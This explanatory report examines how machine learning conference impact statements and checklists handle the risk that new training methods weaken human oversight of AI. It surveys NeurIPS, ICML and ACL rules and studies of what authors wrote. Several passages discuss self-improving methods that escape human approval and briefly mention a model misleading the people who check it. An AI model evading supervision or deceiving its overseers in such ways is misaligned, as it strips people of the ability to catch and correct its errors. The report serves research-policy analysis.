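# How well machine learning impact statements anticipate safety risks from new capability methods

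## What is an impact statement, and when does it anticipate a safety risk?

An impact statement is a passage in a research paper in which the authors discuss how their work might benefit or harm society. Some authors title it "broader impact" or "ethics statement". The practice took hold in machine learning, the branch of computer science that builds systems which learn from data, in 2020. That year the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the field's largest conferences, began asking authors to include a statement in their submissions. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which has similar standing, now asks for one too.

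In an impact statement, authors might foresee that a new training method will make AI systems harder for people to supervise and correct. Whether they foresee this harm, and whether anyone can act on their warning, depends partly on how the field publishes its work.

### From submission to decision

Machine learning conferences are publishers as well as meetings. Researchers submit full papers, and acceptance at NeurIPS or ICML counts for as much as publication in a good journal, sometimes more. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML 2026 received 24,661 submissions from 76,159 authors and accepted 6,552 papers, or 26.6%.

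NeurIPS (2026) describes how it reviews papers in its main track handbook. The authors upload a single anonymous file. Several reviewers, who are researchers in the field and often have their own submissions, read and score the paper. An area chair, who oversees a set of papers, checks the reviews and writes an initial summary of what would sway the decision. The authors then respond to the reviewers but may not revise the paper at this stage, and the reviewers and area chair discuss it. Finally, the area chair and a senior area chair decide whether to accept the paper, under the program chairs who run the process. If it is accepted, the authors upload a final version, which they can revise in response to the reviews.

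Reviewers spend most of their effort on the science. On the ICML form that Kim, Deng and colleagues reproduce, reviewers rate soundness, presentation, significance and originality from 1 to 4. The form has one question on the work's societal impact, and reviewers enter "yes" if they find the authors' discussion adequate.

The public can often read the paper before any of this happens. A preprint is a version that authors post on an open website, such as arXiv, without waiting for reviewers. ICML lets authors post one and give talks on the work during review, as long as they do not advertise it as an ICML submission. NeurIPS accepts preprints too. Full papers for ICML 2026 were due on January 28 and the conference opened on July 6, so a method posted on the day of the deadline had been public for more than five months by then. Other laboratories could have copied it in that time, whatever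 reviewers thought of its dangers.

### Statements, checklists, flags and reviews

*Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (2025), a paper on language models that carry out tasks for a user, has an impact statement of fairly typical length, a couple of short paragraphs. The stated aim is to let such systems improve by interacting with their environment, "thereby reducing reliance on costly human supervision". The authors add that their current models struggle with simple jobs such as booking flights, but that later self-improvement methods might produce models with superhuman abilities. They also raise the need to preserve human values while that happens.

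Many authors write less. In an opt-out, the authors say only that the question of impact does not apply to their paper. ICML supplies a text that comes close to an opt-out, which authors may copy word for word. In it, they say that their work aims to advance machine learning and has many potential consequences for society, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here".

NeurIPS now relies mainly on a paper checklist, a list of questions that authors answer and attach to the submission. The 2026 template has sixteen questions, each answered yes, no or not applicable, with room for a justification of a sentence or two. The tenth asks whether the paper discusses both positive and negative effects on society. A reader can learn from a "yes" that a discussion exists and where to find it, but not how good it is. Under the template's guidelines, "not applicable" amounts to a claim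 that the work has no societal impact at all. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models with Intrinsic Exploration* (2025), a paper on training models by rewarding their successful attempts, gave that answer.

An ethics flag is a request from an ordinary reviewer or area chair for a second look at a paper on ethical grounds. On the ICML form, it is an optional box above a list of expertise that might help, such as privacy or legal compliance. The flag can trigger an ethics review, a second review by people the conference has chosen to judge ethical questions. In its call for volunteers, NeurIPS asks these reviewers to give feedback on risks and harms and to recommend mitigations that authors could add when they revise. Their role is only advisory; the main program committee decides which papers to accept and, in rare cases, rejects one on ethical grounds.

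Ethics reviewers are also few. Kim, Deng and colleagues counted 56 at ICML 2026, or one for every 440 submissions, alongside 17,886 ordinary reviewers. Whether a paper gets an ethics review therefore depends almost entirely on an ordinary reviewer thinking to tick the box.

### What a new method can do to oversight

A capability method is a training or design technique meant to make AI systems able to do more. Most need some source of correction. One source is external supervision, which is any signal from outside the model used in training to indicate what is right, such as a person's label on a photograph, a rating of a chatbot's answer, or a test of whether a program the model wrote works. Human oversight is people's ability to see what an AI system does, judge it, and correct or stop it. An oversight risk is the risk that a method makes human oversight weaker or harder.

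External supervision and human oversight often go together, since people who label or rate a model's output see a good deal of what it produces. But a method can have one without the other. In *Experience-Handoff Reinforcement Learning for Recursive Self-Improvement*, Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2026) train a language model to attempt a task, reflect on the attempt, and edit a short list of tips, or "playbook", that goes into its input for the next attempt. To score an edit during training, they run a fresh attempt with the new playbook and take the reward from a program that checks the result. This method still has external supervision, because the checking program is separate from the model.

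Human oversight is less secure. The model writes guidance for its own later behavior, training favors whatever guidance raises the score, and no person has to approve any of it. After training, the developers freeze the model's parameters, but the playbook keeps changing between attempts, and the model uses each edit without a trial run to score it first. The concern is limited because each playbook serves a single task and the tips are in ordinary language that a person could read, although the method works just as well if nobody reads them.

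Conversely, developers might train a system with almost no human labels and still inspect it closely before they let it act. A method that uses no outside supervision removes one opportunity for people to notice errors, and how much this reduces oversight depends on what other opportunities remain.

### Three harms that go by the name of safety

In AI, the word "safety" covers at least three kinds of harm. The first is accidents, in which a system used with good intentions gets something wrong, as when a program that reads medical scans misses a tumor. The second is misuse, in which someone uses a working system for fraud or worse. The third is loss of human oversight, in which people can no longer tell what a system is doing or cannot correct it in time. This is less visible than the other two and may harm no one at first. The damage comes later, when an accident or misuse goes unnoticed,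 or when an error that someone would once have caught persists and spreads.

The remedies also differ. Developers can reduce accidents by making a system more reliable, and reduce misuse by controlling who has access to it. Neither step restores oversight, and greater reliability may even weaken it, because people tend to stop checking a system that seldom fails.

NeurIPS's guidance for authors covers accidents and misuse more than loss of oversight. Its Code of Ethics lists eight areas of particular concern, including security, surveillance and the environment. Under "Safety", NeurIPS asks researchers to consider whether their technology could "harm, injure or kill people" through direct application, side effects or misuse. An author could discuss loss of oversight as a side effect, but none of the eight areas mentions it explicitly.

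The NeurIPS checklist lists a broader range of harms for authors to consider, including those that arise when a technology is "being used as intended and functioning correctly". Oversight risks usually arise this way. People adopt a new method because it works, and a check that came with the older method disappears. An author looking for failures and malicious users could easily miss this kind of risk.

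### A scale from 0 to 4

No conference grades impact statements on how well they anticipate oversight risks. The scale below was created for the comparisons that follow, and no published study supports it. Its example sentences are also invented, and are about an imaginary method in which a language model scores its own answers and then trains on the scores.

| Grade | What the authors write | Invented example |
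|---|---|---|
| 0 | No harm | "This work advances the training of language models." |
| 1 | A generic harm | "Like any powerful technique, our method could be misused." |
| 2 | Weaker oversight, as a harm | "Our method may make AI systems harder for people to supervise." |
| 3 | The path from this method to weaker oversight | "The model marks its own answers, so a mistake in its marking enters the next round of training, and no person is in a position to notice." |
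| 4 | The path, with a test or a mitigation | "We therefore had people mark a sample after every round, and stopped training when their marks and the model's drifted apart." |

Since NeurIPS allows authors to discuss harms anywhere in the paper, each paper receives the grade of its best passage, whatever the heading. The scale measures only how well the passage anticipates safety risks, not its overall quality, so a thoughtful page on privacy gets a 1.

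The "not applicable" answer in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models with Intrinsic Exploration* scores 0, and so does ICML's ready-made text, in which authors acknowledge consequences without naming a harm. A paper on the playbook method would score 3 if it explained that the model writes guidance for its own later attempts and that no person has to approve that guidance.

*Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* is harder to score. It presents a reduced need for human supervision as a benefit, and its stated concern is whether human values will survive as models improve themselves. A generous reader might take this as a concern about control and give it a 2. On a stricter reading it is a 1, since it does not connect the loss of supervision with the danger. The stricter reading seems better, because a scale that rewarded any appearance of the word "supervision" would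 count a statement as anticipating a risk when it was only describing a benefit.

### Why a mention is not yet a forecast

The sentence "This method may weaken human oversight" could be true of almost any advance in AI, and no later event could show it to be false. To make a forecast, authors must state what will change, by what route, and under which conditions, so that others can check whether the predicted effect occurs. A rough test is whether the sentence would fit equally well in a paper on some other method. If it would, it tells readers nothing about the method in its own paper. Sentences at grades 1 and 2 would usually fit elsewhere, and a sentence at grade 3 should not.

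Anticipating safety risks is hard for authors. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, describe an earlier trial in which nanoscience researchers had to include a risk register in their applications for a British research grant. Very few applicants addressed effects on the environment, and none addressed future effects on society. Most listed fairly minor risks, such as those to laboratory safety. In interviews, they said they lacked guidance on how to assess impacts and felt "out of their depth". The applicants who engaged more with the larger effects had brought in specialists from other disciplines. Nanoscience is a different field from machine learning, but the trial gives some reason to expect that researchers who are asked to list risks without guidance will list immediate, minor ones.

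The scale grades how specific a statement is, not whether its forecast is correct. A statement can get a high grade for describing in detail how a method would weaken oversight, even if that never happens, and a vague warning can still turn out to be right. Checking a statement's accuracy would require looking years later at what became of the method.

### What use is a forecast that changes nothing?

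By the time a paper reaches a conference, the research is over and the preprint may be months old. A forecast in an impact statement will therefore seldom change the project it describes. Prunkl and colleagues contrast conferences with funders and with the boards that approve studies on human subjects, both of which step in much earlier.

Other people can still use an impact statement. Prunkl and colleagues argue that researchers know their own work and its technical limits, so they can point out risks that might otherwise be missed, early enough for regulators to prepare. Fellow researchers can work on a remedy. Comparing many statements can also show where a field agrees or disagrees about a danger, and writing them may affect what researchers choose to work on next. A statement that describes an oversight risk can prompt specific precautions. If an engineer who wants to adopt the playbook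 method reads that no person has to approve the model's edits, she has a reason to log every edit and have someone read a sample, which she would not get from a warning that the method "could be misused".

Prunkl and colleagues also warn that impact statements can give readers a false sense of security if authors understate a risk or leave it out. They suggest that asking computer scientists to predict social consequences could trivialize the subject, much as it would be odd to ask ethicists to certify that an algorithm is computationally feasible. This second objection is weaker for forecasts of oversight risks than for most others, because the first step is to work out which check the method removes and what would catch an error afterwards. That is a technical task, and authors know more about it than anyone. They are much less qualified to predict whether companies that adopt the method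 will also drop their other checks.

The danger of false security is harder to dismiss, because when a paper does not warn about oversight, readers cannot tell whether its authors judged the risk small or never considered it.

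## What have conferences asked authors to write, and what did they drop?

NeurIPS first required impact statements in 2020. Two years earlier, in *It's Time to Do Something*, Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues (2018) had already urged computer scientists to use peer review to make authors discuss the harms of their research as well as its benefits. They wrote as members of the Future of Computing Academy, a group within the Association for Computing Machinery, a major professional society in computing.

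### The 2018 proposal

Hecht and colleagues complained that computer scientists justify their papers and grant applications by the good the work will do and almost never mention its negative effects. They compared this to a medical profession that wrote about the benefits of treatments but ignored the side effects. They proposed that reviewers require authors to "rigorously consider all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative" and to support their claims about impacts, for instance by citing earlier research or articles in reputable news outlets.

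Under this proposal, reviewers would judge how well authors disclosed harms, not how large the harms were. They would reject a paper on predicting illness from social media data if it didn't discuss privacy. But if authors admitted that their work would probably do more harm than good, Hecht and colleagues would still have let them publish it. They wanted the profession to respond by making it harder for researchers who kept choosing harmful projects to get jobs or promotions. They were stricter about grant applications because they saw no reason for taxpayers to fund research that would hurt them.

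The scope of an impact statement depends on which impacts count as "reasonable". Hecht and colleagues wanted reviewers to be lenient at first, and suggested that authors should address a negative impact if it had already received significant media coverage. This test works for job losses or invasions of privacy, which newspapers had covered for years, but it works badly for the oversight risks of a new training method, because journalists cannot have written about a method before it is published.

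The harms in Hecht and colleagues' worked examples include low pay for online pieceworkers, the energy use of blockchains and the loss of jobs to automation. None is about people losing the ability to supervise AI. The closest example is a device that lets disabled people do something alone that once required a paid helper. Hecht and colleagues would have its inventor discuss both the helper's lost job and the companionship the user might lose. An author whose method replaces human labelers could similarly ask what else the labelers were doing, such as noticing when a model's answers looked strange.

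They also expected some authors to paste the same "boilerplate" into multiple papers. They discouraged this but thought even boilerplate would be better than the lack of discussion they saw around them.

### What NeurIPS required in 2020

In its *Call For Papers* (2020), NeurIPS told authors to include a statement of their work's potential broader impact, "including its ethical aspects and future societal consequences", and to discuss both positive and negative outcomes. The statement did not count toward the eight-page limit.

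NeurIPS (2020) added an exemption in its answers to authors' questions. Authors could write that the discussion was not applicable if their work was "very theoretical" or "general enough that there is no particular application foreseen". For theoretical papers, the organizers supplied a sentence: "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence."

For oversight risks, the exemption for general work matters more than the one for theory. A method for training any language model with fewer human labels has no particular application, and much of its value comes from being general. So from the first year, the rules let researchers opt out for many capability methods.

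The organizers gave conflicting accounts of the statements' role in review. In the call, they warned that they might reject a submission on ethical grounds "regardless of scientific quality or contribution", but in their answers to authors, they said "No" when asked whether a paper could be rejected solely because of its broader impact section. In NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020), they asked reviewers to say whether the section was adequate and, separately, whether the paper raised ethical concerns, but told them not to let any such concerns affect their rating. Michael Littman, the communications chair, said in VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact* (2020) that the statements would appear only in final versions, to protect authors' anonymity. In their answers, however, the organizers told authors to include the section in the version for review.

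Most of this is consistent if reviewers could reject a paper for unethical research but not for a poor statement. Jessica Hullman reached roughly that reading in a blog post, *The NeurIPS 2020 broader impacts experiment* (2020), but noticed that a candid statement might alert a reviewer to a danger they would otherwise have missed, and the reviewer could then flag the paper. An author who knew of a risk that others didn't would therefore be slightly safer not mentioning it. This is a particular problem for oversight risks, because the authors may be the only people who have thought about which checks their method removes.

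After the decisions, the chairs reported that they had rejected four papers for ethical reasons and none for lacking a statement. Confusion about the rules continued after the conference. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation* (2022) says that under the 2020 rules a paper could not be rejected solely on ethical grounds, which is hard to reconcile with the call for papers.

Researchers also disagreed about whether the requirement was a good idea. Roger Grosse of the Vector Institute, a research center in Toronto, thought it would "lead to trivialization of important issues". Deborah Raji of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, answered that kind of objection by saying that authors who left such questions to specialists misunderstood their responsibility. She told VentureBeat that researchers need to think about the uses of AI research themselves because it reaches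 the market so quickly.

### What changed in 2021

The program chairs of the next conference ended the separate section. In *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) told authors they could discuss negative effects wherever in the paper seemed most natural. The requirement moved to NeurIPS's *Checklist* (2021), which included the question "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" The chairs preferred a "yes" to most of the checklist's questions, but wrote that "no" was sometimes fine and was not a reason to reject a paper. They also promised to tell reviewers to reward authors for being open about harms rather than punish them.

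Beygelzimer and colleagues said they drew on a survey of authors after the 2020 conference, a workshop on broader impacts and practices in other fields. They concluded that authors wanted more guidance on doing research responsibly and more freedom in how they discussed it. They also put the checklist in the paper template so that authors would consider these questions early, though authors can still leave a checklist until the deadline, as they can a standalone statement.

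NeurIPS dropped the compulsory section but continued to ask about impacts. In its 2026 handbook, it tells authors that they don't need a section titled "broader impacts" but should still consider potential negative effects.

The change that probably mattered most to authors was that a discussion of harms, which didn't count toward the page limit in 2020, had to fit within it from 2021. The chairs raised the limit from eight pages to nine and encouraged authors to give priority to societal impacts when using the extra space. But authors could still use the ninth page for another experiment, and a reviewer who scores papers mainly on their science is more likely to reward an experiment than a paragraph on oversight.

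The chairs gave more specific examples of negative effects than the 2020 call contained: disinformation, surveillance, the environmental impact of training huge models, fairness, privacy and security. The list would have given authors a better idea of what to write about, but it did not include human oversight.

### ICML brings the section back

ICML (2023) gave authors guidelines based on the NeurIPS checklist. These included a question about negative effects and suggested that authors look for "a direct path to negative applications". In 2024, ICML instead required a separate impact statement. Under the rule, which Hullman quotes in the blog post *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement*, authors had to put the statement in its own section before the references, and it did not count toward the page limit. This was close to the form that NeurIPS had dropped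 three years earlier.

ICML also gave authors with little to say a ready-made statement. It warned them to consider whether their work deserved more discussion, because the statement "will be apparent if the paper is later flagged for ethics review". That warning is a weak deterrent for authors who don't expect their paper to be flagged. Hullman found the text slightly amusing because authors who use it are in effect calling their work hugely consequential and then saying no more.

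ICML then narrowed its expectations. In its *Publication Ethics* for 2024, it asked authors to explain their decisions and possible mitigations "whenever there are risks" associated with a method, its application or its data. In the 2025 version, the risks had to be "directly associated" with the work, and ICML "strongly encouraged" authors to propose mitigations where feasible. ICML also softened its human rights example, which concerns a paper on weapons. In 2024 it said the authors should include recommendations for reducing the risks, and in 2025 it said they "may also suggest" them.

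The 2025 page also introduced a scope clause, which limits the risks authors have to cover. Under it, authors need not comprehensively address risks from "general-purpose methods being applied in unforeseeable or speculative ways", which "may fall outside the reasonable scope of the research". ICML's *Research Ethics* for 2026 repeats the clause word for word.

### The current rules elsewhere

In its checklist guidelines, NeurIPS (2026) expects many papers to be foundational research not tied to a particular application, and asks authors to point out a negative application only if there is a direct path to it. Its example is deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings of people. Authors who improve the quality of generative models may reasonably mention deepfakes, but those who propose a generic algorithm for optimizing neural networks need not mention that it could help people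 train deepfake models faster. By that example, most papers on capability methods would have little to report. However, the example is about misuse, and NeurIPS gives no comparable example for a method that removes a check on the model it trains.

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the third of the field's large general conferences, encourages but does not require authors to add an ethics statement of up to a page, which does not count toward the page limit. Authors who see no risk can leave it out, so readers learn even less from a missing statement than from ICML's ready-made text.

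The conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main society for research on language technology, share a reviewing service called ACL Rolling Review. In its *Responsible NLP Research checklist*, adapted largely from the 2021 NeurIPS checklist, authors must say whether they discussed "any potential risks" and justify a "no". As at NeurIPS, a "no" is not grounds for rejection, but the organizers will reject a paper without review if its authors systematically leave out both the justifications and the pointers to relevant sections. The organizers also expect many papers to be foundational, as NeurIPS does, and encourage authors to discuss risks if they see a path to any application, positive or negative.

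ACL Rolling Review's recommended mitigations include "mechanisms to monitor how a system learns from feedback over time", which comes closer to oversight than anything in the conferences' lists of harms. An author who applied this suggestion to a method in which a model learns from its own scores would have part of a grade 4 passage, which describes how the method weakens oversight and offers a remedy. But the organizers don't name the harm that monitoring would address, so authors who have not already thought of that harm have little reason to choose this remedy.

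The ACL conferences now also publish the completed checklist with each accepted paper, starting with EMNLP, one of the society's main meetings. ACL Rolling Review announced the rule in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025). The organizers hope that authors will think harder about answers that everyone can see. Readers can also sometimes tell from the reason given for a "no" whether the authors considered a risk at all. In 2021 NeurIPS only encouraged authors to attach the checklist to the final paper, but in its 2026 handbook it instructs them to include it.

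### Should authors of general methods be excused?

There are good arguments for ICML's scope clause. Someone who invents a faster way to train neural networks cannot know everything that people will do with those networks. If a conference insisted on a full account, the inventor would have to guess, and Prunkl and colleagues warn that impact statements can become "overly speculative" and that researchers may resent writing them. The NeurIPS organizers acknowledge in the *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) that ethical effects are hard to assess because they are often indirect. Harm may appear only when someone deploys an application, after many papers have each contributed a little. A limit on scope also protects authors from reviewers who might otherwise delay any paper by naming a remote danger. Hecht and colleagues wanted much more disclosure than they saw, but still asked only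 for disclosure of "reasonable" impacts.

Hecht and colleagues answered the argument from uncertainty before ICML wrote the clause. They pointed out that authors already speculate whenever they claim that their work will benefit society. Under the clause, an author may predict in the introduction that a general method will speed up science, then decline to discuss a harm that is no more speculative. The clause also gives the most latitude to general-purpose methods, which can spread into more systems than any single application.

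For oversight risks, the dispute is about what "directly associated" means. Researchers who develop a training method know whether a person, or a test outside the model, still checks the signal that the model learns from. This is a property of the method, so they can know it without foreseeing any application. On a strict reading, then, the clause excuses authors from predicting how companies will use their method, but not from stating which check it removes.

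That seems the better reading, but ICML leaves the choice to authors, who are often short of time and have a ready-made text they can use. Many will probably take "general-purpose" and "speculative" to cover anything about human control of AI. ICML could prevent this by adding a sentence to its rules that asks authors who present a training method to name any outside check the method makes unnecessary.

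Hullman suggests instead that machine learning researchers discuss impacts alongside related work and cite what critics have already written. She doubts that they have the training or the incentives to write good impact statements from scratch. Her approach would suit well-studied harms such as bias. A commenter on her post objected that researchers doing novel work may find no critical work to cite, and would cite anything that met the requirement. The objection is strongest for new capability methods, which the 2018 test of media coverage would also miss.

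### Where an oversight risk would fit

Besides general instructions, conferences give authors and reviewers lists of harms. The table lists the eight areas in the NeurIPS Code of Ethics and the six categories that ICML gives reviewers for ethics flags, with a judgment of whether an oversight risk could fit under each.

| List | Category | What it covers | Room for an oversight risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
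| NeurIPS | Safety | Injury or death through use, side effects or misuse | Yes, as a side effect that leads to injury |
| NeurIPS | Security | Security vulnerabilities and serious accidents after deployment | Yes, if a missing check could let an accident happen |
| NeurIPS | Discrimination | Use of a technology to exclude people or deny them services | No |
| NeurIPS | Surveillance | Bulk collection and analysis of data about people | No |
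| NeurIPS | Deception and harassment | Fraud, impersonation, hate speech and abuse | No, unless a model's deception of its supervisors counts |
| NeurIPS | Environment | Emissions, fossil fuels and consumption | No |
| NeurIPS | Human rights | Illegal activity and denial of rights | No |
| NeurIPS | Bias and fairness | Bias against groups in models or data | No |
| ICML | Discrimination, bias and fairness | Unfair applications, such as hiring algorithms | No |
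| ICML | Inappropriate potential applications and impact | Applications with a direct link to human rights, such as weapons | Yes, under the word "impact" |
| ICML | Responsible research practice | Consent, documentation and approval for studies on people | No |
| ICML | Privacy and security | Mainly data that could identify individuals | Hardly |
| ICML | Legal compliance | Data protection, copyright and the EU's AI Act | Only if a law already requires the oversight |
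| ICML | Research integrity | Plagiarism, fraud and collusion | No |

Of the fourteen categories, Security fits best. Under it, NeurIPS asks about serious accidents in real environments and expects researchers who find such a risk to take "concrete steps" against it. But an author has to trace how the risk could lead to an accident, and showing only that people will find it harder to notice a model's errors is not enough. Deception fits less well because NeurIPS's examples are all about people who use a system to deceive or abuse others. They don't include a model misleading the people checking it, which would be a serious oversight problem.

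The longest entry on ICML's list covers legal compliance and describes eight practices that the EU's AI Act bans, including manipulating people subliminally and collecting facial images in bulk to build recognition databases. All eight concern what a finished system does to the public, so a training method that makes a model harder for its developers to correct would not violate any of these bans.

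Elsewhere in its Code, NeurIPS asks researchers to release enough information about their systems "to enable external scrutiny and auditing". That would help outsiders inspect a model after training, but it would not replace a check that the method had removed during training. An author could comply fully without considering whether anyone could still catch the model's mistakes while it was being trained.

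The categories also affect how reviewers can raise concerns about oversight. At NeurIPS, reviewers flag papers for potential violations of the Code of Ethics, and a method that weakens oversight does not violate the code. A reviewer could allege at most that the authors anticipated the risk and failed to communicate it. At ICML, the closest category is "inappropriate potential applications", whose example is weapons. A reviewer concerned about a model that grades its own work would have to flag a paper on training language models under that category.

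## What did authors write about?

The statements from 2020 are the best evidence of what authors wrote, because that was the only year NeurIPS required a separate section in every paper. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, gathered the statements from all 1,898 papers in the 2020 proceedings and matched them to the authors' subject areas, employers and countries. They measured length, counted words and marked which authors had opted out. Their collection leaves out rejected papers, which were most of the more than 9,000 submissions.

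### How much authors wrote

The average statement was 169 words long, or about seven sentences, and the median was 138 words. The shortest consisted of the words "Not applicable". The longest, in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3, was 4,337 words.

Ashurst and colleagues counted 185 opt-outs, or 10% of the papers. They treated every statement of more than 60 words as a real attempt and sorted the 361 shorter ones by hand. Some were hard to classify. Some authors implied that the question did not apply to them but then named a real application, and others said only that their method "brings risk". The researchers found 74 statements ambiguous and counted 45 of them as opt-outs, so a different reader could have put the opt-out rate anywhere from 7% to 11%.

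Opt-out rates varied much more by subject area than by employer or region. In theory, 25% of papers opted out, compared with 2% in applications. The other three-quarters of theory papers included some kind of statement, even though NeurIPS had said that very theoretical work could decline. Papers on capability methods mostly belong to neither group. They tend to be submitted under deep learning or reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Both areas mix theoretical and applied work, so little can be inferred about capability papers from the difference between theory and applications.

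Ashurst and colleagues counted synonyms to find out whether authors wrote more about benefits than harms. The average statement contained 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative", and 1.3 of "strength" and 0.6 of "limitation". They call this a crude measure. An author who writes that a method could be used in healthcare probably means it as a benefit, but may not use any word on the list. The count also misses risks presented as benefits, as when the 2025 paper on self-challenging agents described a reduced need for human supervision as a saving.

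### What "safety" and "robustness" meant

The word "safety" occurs 202 times in the 2020 statements, so at most 202 of them, or 11%, contain it. "Privacy" occurs 403 times. "Bias", "biases" and "fairness" together occur 884 times, and "robust", "robustness" and "adversarial" together occur 865 times. Ashurst and colleagues listed the thirty most common words that they judged to be about effects on society. All of these words are on the list, and "safety" is last. "Oversight" is not on the list, so it occurs no more often than "safety".

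Word counts do not show what authors meant. In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read a sample of 300 statements from the same year and grouped the consequences by theme. Bias came up in 24% of the statements, robustness and reliability in 21%, privacy in 19%, the environment and interpretability in about 10% each, and labor in 6%. Given the sample size, the larger figures could be off by about five percentage points either way.

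Authors used "robustness" to mean that a model keeps working when its input is unusual or someone has tampered with it. They often worried about adversarial attacks, in which someone makes a small change to an input, such as a photograph, so that the model misreads it. When they wrote about safe use, they meant predictions reliable enough for something like a self-driving car. These concerns are about accidents and misuse. A driving system could meet both standards even if nobody could explain its decisions or correct them in time, so a statement that covers only these concerns scores 1 on the scale from 0 to 4.

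Interpretability, which is how well people can understand the way a model reaches its answers, is the theme closest to human oversight. A tenth of authors raised it, but some of them may have been presenting techniques that make models easier to understand, which would improve oversight rather than threaten it.

### Who is supposed to prevent the harm?

When NeurIPS stopped requiring a separate impact section in 2021, most authors left out any discussion of impact. In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues found such a discussion in 768 papers, or 32.9%. Discussions in the main body of the paper had a median length of 113 words, down from just under 140 the year before.

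The figure of 32.9% may be too low. Liu and colleagues wrote a program that searched each paper and its appendix for five phrases, such as "societal impact" and "negative impact", and copied the text from there to the next heading. To check for misses, they read twelve of the 1,566 papers without a match and found no discussion of impact. But twelve is a small sample, and if a fifth of the 1,566 had discussed impact in other words, there would still have been a 7% chance of finding none. Discussions of oversight would be especially easy to miss, because an author could write under "Limitations", without using any of the five phrases, that people can no longer check a model's answers.

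Liu and colleagues read a random sample of 231 statements. Authors described what malicious people might do with the work in 14% of them and warned about uses outside the intended setting in 18%. The same few harms came up repeatedly, such as deepfakes, fake news and surveillance. Liu and colleagues recommend that authors also consider harms caused by people with good intentions, which would include most oversight risks.

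Authors proposed mitigations in only 26 of the 231 statements (11%) and implemented mitigations in five (2.2%). In one of the five, the authors worried about the energy needed to train a type of neural network and pointed to their own algorithm, which needed less computation. Reducing computation may well have been the paper's purpose anyway.

Many authors left preventing harm to someone else. Some left it to practitioners, the people who apply a method to real problems, and asked them to take "care" or "caution" without explaining how. Others placed responsibility on their subfield. In a paper on clustering, which means sorting data into groups, the authors wrote that such methods "in general have potential issues with fairness and privacy" and that they did not expect their work to add to them. Others said that future work would have to deal with the problem, for instance by studying how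 to measure a model's uncertainty.

These answers can be reasonable. A hospital knows more about its patients than the inventor of a clustering method does, and a slightly better clustering method does not create the privacy problem. The answers work less well for oversight risks. A practitioner who receives a finished model cannot restore a check that its developers left out of training, and may not know that it is missing. The appeal to the subfield also fails to account for cumulative effects, because if twenty papers each remove a little human checking, each paper's authors can truthfully write that they add little to a known problem, and nobody describes the total loss.

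At least one statement from 2021 came close to describing an oversight risk. It discussed misalignment, in which an AI system pursues something other than what people want, and suggested collecting data on human preferences to "fine-tune and filter trained agents before deployment". The passage would probably get a 2, because filtering by human preference makes sense only if people might otherwise lose control of what the agents do. To score higher, it would have had to explain how the paper's own method contributed to the danger. It left the filtering to whoever deployed such agents later. Liu and colleagues did not count how many authors raised this kind of concern.

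### Why were the statements so thin?

Prunkl and colleagues predicted many of these shortcomings before the first large studies appeared. They pointed out that foundational research can have so many applications that even social scientists who specialize in impacts would struggle to predict its effects. NeurIPS had given authors little guidance and had not explained exactly what the statements were for. Prunkl and colleagues expected authors working to a deadline to spend their time on the research, since the statement had little effect on acceptance. Authors would also feel pressure to emphasize benefits, especially if they worked for a company, and might discuss only minor risks or ones that did not threaten their employer.

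In *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, Abuhamad and Rheault (2020) surveyed 50 researchers, 74% of whom had submitted a paper to NeurIPS that year. Most of those who wrote a statement spent less than two hours on it, and about 84% wrote it without help from anyone besides their co-authors. More than 75% believed that the statement did not affect the decision on their paper, and almost 90% said it was unclear how reviewers would assess it. One respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." When asked what would have helped, 92% wanted examples of statements.

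The answers about time and incentives fit the prediction well. The answers about difficulty are more surprising, because almost half the authors did not find the statement challenging, and 43% felt confident or very confident that theirs met the requirement. Given how short the statements were, it seems more likely that authors found the task easy because they did not attempt the hard part than because it was easier than Prunkl and colleagues expected.

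The survey is weak evidence about authors in general. Abuhamad and Rheault recruited volunteers through mailing lists, chat groups and social media, and about 37 of the 50 volunteers had submitted papers. People with strong feelings about the requirement were probably more likely to reply.

Company pressure is harder to detect. Ashurst and colleagues found that 39% of the 2020 papers had at least one author in industry, and 13% had one at Google. Teams working entirely in industry opted out slightly less often than academics (7% compared with 11%), though the 7% represents only eight opt-outs. So there is no sign that company researchers avoided writing statements, but length and opt-out rates can't show whether they avoided particular subjects.

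Authors also disagreed about what the statement was for. Some discussed only the effects on their own technical field, and others discussed only whether their paper created a new kind of impact. Some considered only immediate effects, such as those within six months, a limit that would exclude nearly every oversight risk. Others closely followed the four prompts in the NeurIPS template.

Ashurst and colleagues found evidence for two of the bad outcomes that Prunkl and colleagues had predicted, poor quality and the trivialization of ethics. They thought others, such as resentment among researchers, could not be judged from the statements alone. Ashurst helped write the predictions, so this test of them is not fully independent. Other studies in this small literature also share researchers. All three researchers who coded the 300 statements from 2020 also worked on the study of the 2021 statements,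 as did Abuhamad.

### Other conferences and later years

Later studies of other conferences found much the same pattern. For *Ethical Concern Identification in NLP* (2024), Karamolegkou, Hansen and colleagues collected 1,580 ethics statements by searching the ACL Anthology, the ACL's online archive of language technology papers, for section headings such as "Ethics Statement". They found 480 statements among 3,357 papers from 2022 and 1,100 among 4,691 from 2023, a rise from about 14% to 23%. The search would have missed statements under different headings.

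Two of the researchers labeled the statements by hand, and a third settled disagreements. Most of the statements contained disclaimers, for example that the authors had followed the ACL's code of ethics or paid their annotators fairly. In more than a third of the papers, the authors identified no ethical issue. The other authors most often raised bias, misuse, privacy, misinformation, toxic language and the environment.

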